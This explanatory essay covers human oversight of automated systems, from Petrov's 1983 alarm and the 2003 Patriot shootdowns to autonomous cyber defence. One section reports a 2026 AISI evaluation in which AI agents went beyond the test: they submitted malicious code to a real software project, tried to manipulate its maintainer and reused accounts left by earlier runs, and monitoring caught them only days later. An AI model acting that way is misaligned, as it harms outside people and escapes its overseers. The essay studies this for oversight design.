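On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret command centre near Moscow, where a computer searched satellite data for American missile launches. The system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to respond, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). That night the computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

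His reasons for doubting the alarm did not depend on the computer. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main one was that he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite technology. The more reliable ground radar would have picked up real missiles a few minutes after the satellites did, and it showed nothing unusual. Radar and satellites detect missiles in different ways, so they were unlikely to make the same mistake. The radiologists in the lung-scan experiment had no second source, and the altered scans fooled both them and the software.

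Petrov had only minutes to decide. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes, and Petrov's superiors needed part of that. But if he had been wrong, the radar would soon have shown it.

Pavel Podvig, writing on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), praises Petrov's decision but thinks popular accounts exaggerate its effect when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, and Podvig is certain that someone there would have recognised it as false. Even if nobody had, the most drastic step would have been a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. The Soviet Union would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on its own territory.

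If this is right, there would probably have been no war even without Petrov. Most of the protection came from the other people who assessed alarms and from the rule that a warning alone was not enough to launch. A computer that could retaliate by itself would have been far more dangerous. Podvig adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

The incident also tested only half of Petrov's job. He had to reject false alarms, which Podvig says were common, without rejecting a real attack, and no real attack came. His main reason for dismissing the alarm would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. An enemy who knew how he reasoned could have planned such an attack. The operator in Kosack and Krüger's alert system, who has to dismiss decoys, would face the same danger.

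### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode the operator must approve firing (human in the loop), while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it (human on the loop).

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to control each step. Hawley thinks the Army then became complacent. It reduced crews' training and experience while relying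 more on the machine.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* counts nine successes against missiles and two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. With so few engagements, the long-run share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% also excludes false targets that crews decided not to fire at, which are the cases where human control would have helped.

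The first aircraft was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died on 22 March. Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. They had about one minute to decide. According to a Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

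The crew had little information of their own for checking the computer's. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had failed. A longer extract from the inquiry summary, in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, adds that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

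The crew did know that the coalition controlled the skies. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq was therefore American or British. That would have been reason enough not to fire if the computer had reported an aircraft, but it reported a missile. Knowledge of which weapons Iraq had was more useful, and the inquiry concluded that engineers should have used it to tighten the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. This would have protected the Tornado without requiring the crew to doubt the computer's report within a minute.

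After this shootdown, commanders tried to add a second human check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

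The commanders had added a human step that looked like approval, but an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley does not say exactly how much time was available, and he describes nothing the officer knew before the launch that contradicted the track. An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair, because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had followed their training.

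The Air Force then made human control much stricter by withdrawing the batteries' right to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries launched no more missiles in that campaign, and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask another headquarters, so the rule also largely removed the defence against them. It did no damage only because there were no more missiles to stop. In the terms of the earlier model, the Air Force had cut false alarms to zero by accepting that the system might miss every attack.

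A general described the operators' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that a system with a badly trained crew is automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. The Army later taught operators how to question the computer's classifications, but until at least 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

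He wants crews to learn by experience when they can trust the system, and to practise on hard cases instead of drills. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who distrust the automation and insist on close control.

Petrov and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado differed in so many ways that no single difference can explain why he doubted the computer and they didn't. One difference is that other people and the radar could still correct Petrov if he wrongly called the alarm false, while a missile might hit the crew a minute later if they wrongly held their fire.

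### Short of time by nature or by order

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person may have too little time to check an AI system. In nuclear warning the shortage is inherent, because missiles arrive in under half an hour. In other cases commanders create it by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time to think by identifying missile launches faster, as some planners hope. Even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and leaders cannot tell from accuracy statistics whether a particular alarm is false. Research on adversarial inputs has also shown that AI can make errors no person would make, and the reasoning behind an alarm may be impossible to follow. Leaders would therefore have to check each alarm carefully, which could use up the time the AI saved. The Soviet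 satellites were also meant to give leaders more time, and in 1983 the extra minutes were used to decide whether the satellites were wrong.

This objection is strongest if people start checking only after the AI has finished. If evidence from radar or another independent source will arrive anyway, an earlier alarm may still help, because people can prepare while they wait for confirmation. How much it helps depends on how long the check takes, which Amoroso and colleagues do not report.

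Their example of a shortage created by orders comes from Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported, citing anonymous military sources, that Israel's armed forces used AI systems to generate lists of bombing targets. One source said that production had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Specialists had to approve each target, and their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Another source said that reviewers of a system called Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

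These are allegations, and the estimate that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases comes from the same reporting. If they are accurate, the reviewers' check was poorly suited to catching the likely errors. Lavender reportedly misidentified people who had a loose connection to an armed group or none, and a man with no connection would pass the check as easily as a fighter. Longer reviews would help only if reviewers used the time to look at other evidence.

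An order can also change a reviewer's incentives. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides the AI may take the blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. This gives reviewers a reason to agree with the AI even when they have enough time and good information. The reprimand proposed after the F-18 shootdown would have created the opposite incentive by punishing an officer for failing to stop the machine, but it would not have given the next officer more time or a clearer display.

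A commander can correct this kind of shortage by setting a lower quota, but against an incoming missile the only options are automatic action, rules fixed in advance or no defence.

### A reviewer who stopped an AI agent

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people outside the organisation that was testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so ordinary users would not encounter these conditions.

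AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and tried to manipulate the maintainer who reviewed it. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

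AISI gives part of the credit to people and to ordinary good practice. A member of the public who was suspicious of some of the agent's code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI judges that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

However, AISI's staff, not the maintainer, were responsible for overseeing the agent. They could stop it but were not watching it live. The unwanted behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when automated general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual network traffic. Staff began to examine the agent's activity within minutes, worked out what the alert meant and ended all the runs within an hour. They could have stopped the agent earlier, but did not know there was a problem until the alert.

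The maintainer had a much easier task than a developer who faces a long series of permission prompts. Reviewing outside contributions is normal work for a maintainer, and there was presumably no deadline for accepting this one. Nobody gave the same code to an automatic checker or to a group of maintainers, so there is no result to compare with this one. One refusal shows that a person can stop such an attempt, but other maintainers may have accepted malicious code without knowing it yet.

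AISI's count of the agents' behaviour is more complete, because staff searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate still would not apply elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were sound. AISI was not yet sure how far the agent believed its targets were real.

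AISI's remedies depend less on vigilance than the outcome of the incident did. AISI is restricting internet access during these tests and building monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. It also plans extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### The dispute over speed in cyber defence

AISI's staff had time to investigate because the agent's attempts had failed. When an attack is succeeding, each minute a defender spends checking may add to the damage. Security specialists therefore disagree about how much AI should respond on its own.

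Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for caution in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026) reports the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. AI works well with clear signals of success, and an attacker's program gets one when, for instance, malicious software contacts its owner. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

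Mistakes can also hurt defenders more than attackers, who may lose very little when an attack fails. Defenders work on live systems, where a faulty software update can cut off remote access for staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Some company directors, he writes, would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a defensive mistake that does so, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

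This is partly an argument for meaningful control. It is a weaker argument for effective control, because Martin reports no measurements showing that people choose better actions. The point about success signals helps explain why AI agents did so well in hacking contests. Some defensive work also gives a clear signal. After repairing a known flaw, an agent can check that the old attack fails and that the program still runs. It is much harder to test whether an unusual login at 3 a.m. came from an intruder or a travelling employee.

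The NCSC itself is working towards automatic defence. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person. Chismon accepts this goal, so any disagreement within the agency is about timing. He says that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on and that making its actions safe is an unsolved research problem.

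Trade publications have carried stronger versions of the case for automation. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and repair threats at machine speed. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* holds that defenders need agents to answer attackers' agents. Both are opinion pieces. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the practical objection that companies will soon run thousands of AI agents, and no staff could approve every action at that scale. This objection supports reviewing fewer actions, but it doesn't settle whether people should review the ones that could shut down a business.

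### The cost of delay and the cost of a wrong shutdown

Suppose that a program detects signs of an intruder on a company's server. It can shut the server down at once or wait for an analyst. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, D the extra damage an intruder does while the analyst checks, and S the cost of shutting down a healthy server. If the analyst always decides correctly, waiting costs qD per alarm on average and saves (1 − q)S. Automatic shutdown is cheaper when

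q > S / (S + D)

For illustration, let a wrong shutdown cost £5,000 and an intruder do £1,000 of damage a minute.

| Time until the analyst decides | Damage during the delay | Automatic shutdown is cheaper if the share of real alarms exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | £3,000 | 62.5% |
| 15 minutes | £15,000 | 25% |
| 2 hours | £120,000 | 4% |

The same company might therefore want an analyst to decide during the day and a program to decide at night, when the analyst has to wake up and find a laptop. Waiting for an analyst is worthwhile less often if the analyst makes mistakes. If the analyst in the second row recognised only half of the false alarms, automatic shutdown would be cheaper than waiting when more than about 14% of alarms were real.

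The result also depends on what the server does. If it runs a hospital's records, wrongly shutting it down could cost far more than £5,000, and the thresholds would rise. Damage also rarely grows at a steady rate. An intruder may spend days looking around and then encrypt everything within minutes, so a delay that does little harm early in the attack may be disastrous later.

An attacker can use decoys to lower the share of alarms that are real. Suppose half the alarms are real and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check one, which makes automatic shutdown the better choice. If the attacker then adds eight decoys for each real attack, only one alarm in ten is real. For every ten alarms, the program would shut down nine healthy servers at a cost of £45,000, and the attacker would not have had to break into any of them. If enough analysts were available to check all ten alarms at once, the delay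 would cost only £15,000.

With a single analyst, though, the decoys create a queue. If the ten alarms arrive together and the analyst takes them in random order, he or she decides on the real one after 82.5 minutes on average. That delay costs £82,500, more than the nine wrong shutdowns would. Human review protects this company against decoys only if it has enough analysts to keep up.

Often a better option is to act automatically in a way that a person can quickly undo. If the program only disconnects the server and an analyst can reconnect it after a 15-minute check, a wrong decision might cost £500 instead of £5,000. Automatic action would then be cheaper whenever more than about 3% of alarms were real. The analyst still corrects mistakes, but the intruder loses access during the check. An air-defence crew can reverse a mistaken launch only in the seconds while the interceptor is in flight.

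The NCSC's framework for judging the risk of automating an action has five considerations: whether the action can be reversed, how many systems it reaches, how much it affects them, how critical they are and how predictable the result is. Disconnecting one employee's laptop would be low-risk on most of these, unlike changing the firewall for a whole company. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

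Other official advice is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several countries, says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Information Security Buzz reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep strong human oversight and put resilience and reversibility before efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the agency's guidance that an agent is not ready for use if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. This advice is professional judgment about risk and does not include a test of whether supervised agents stop more attacks.

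A UK government pilot offers some evidence about the limits of human review. *When AI leaves the lab* describes how the pilot team used advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in departments' public code. The team filtered out findings in which it had low confidence, which kept human reviewers focused on the rest. But every confirmed weakness still had to go through the existing repair process, and the team warns against overwhelming the people who run it. The pilot looked for weaknesses before an attack, when a day's delay may do no harm, but the same delay during an attack would leave an intruder free to continue.
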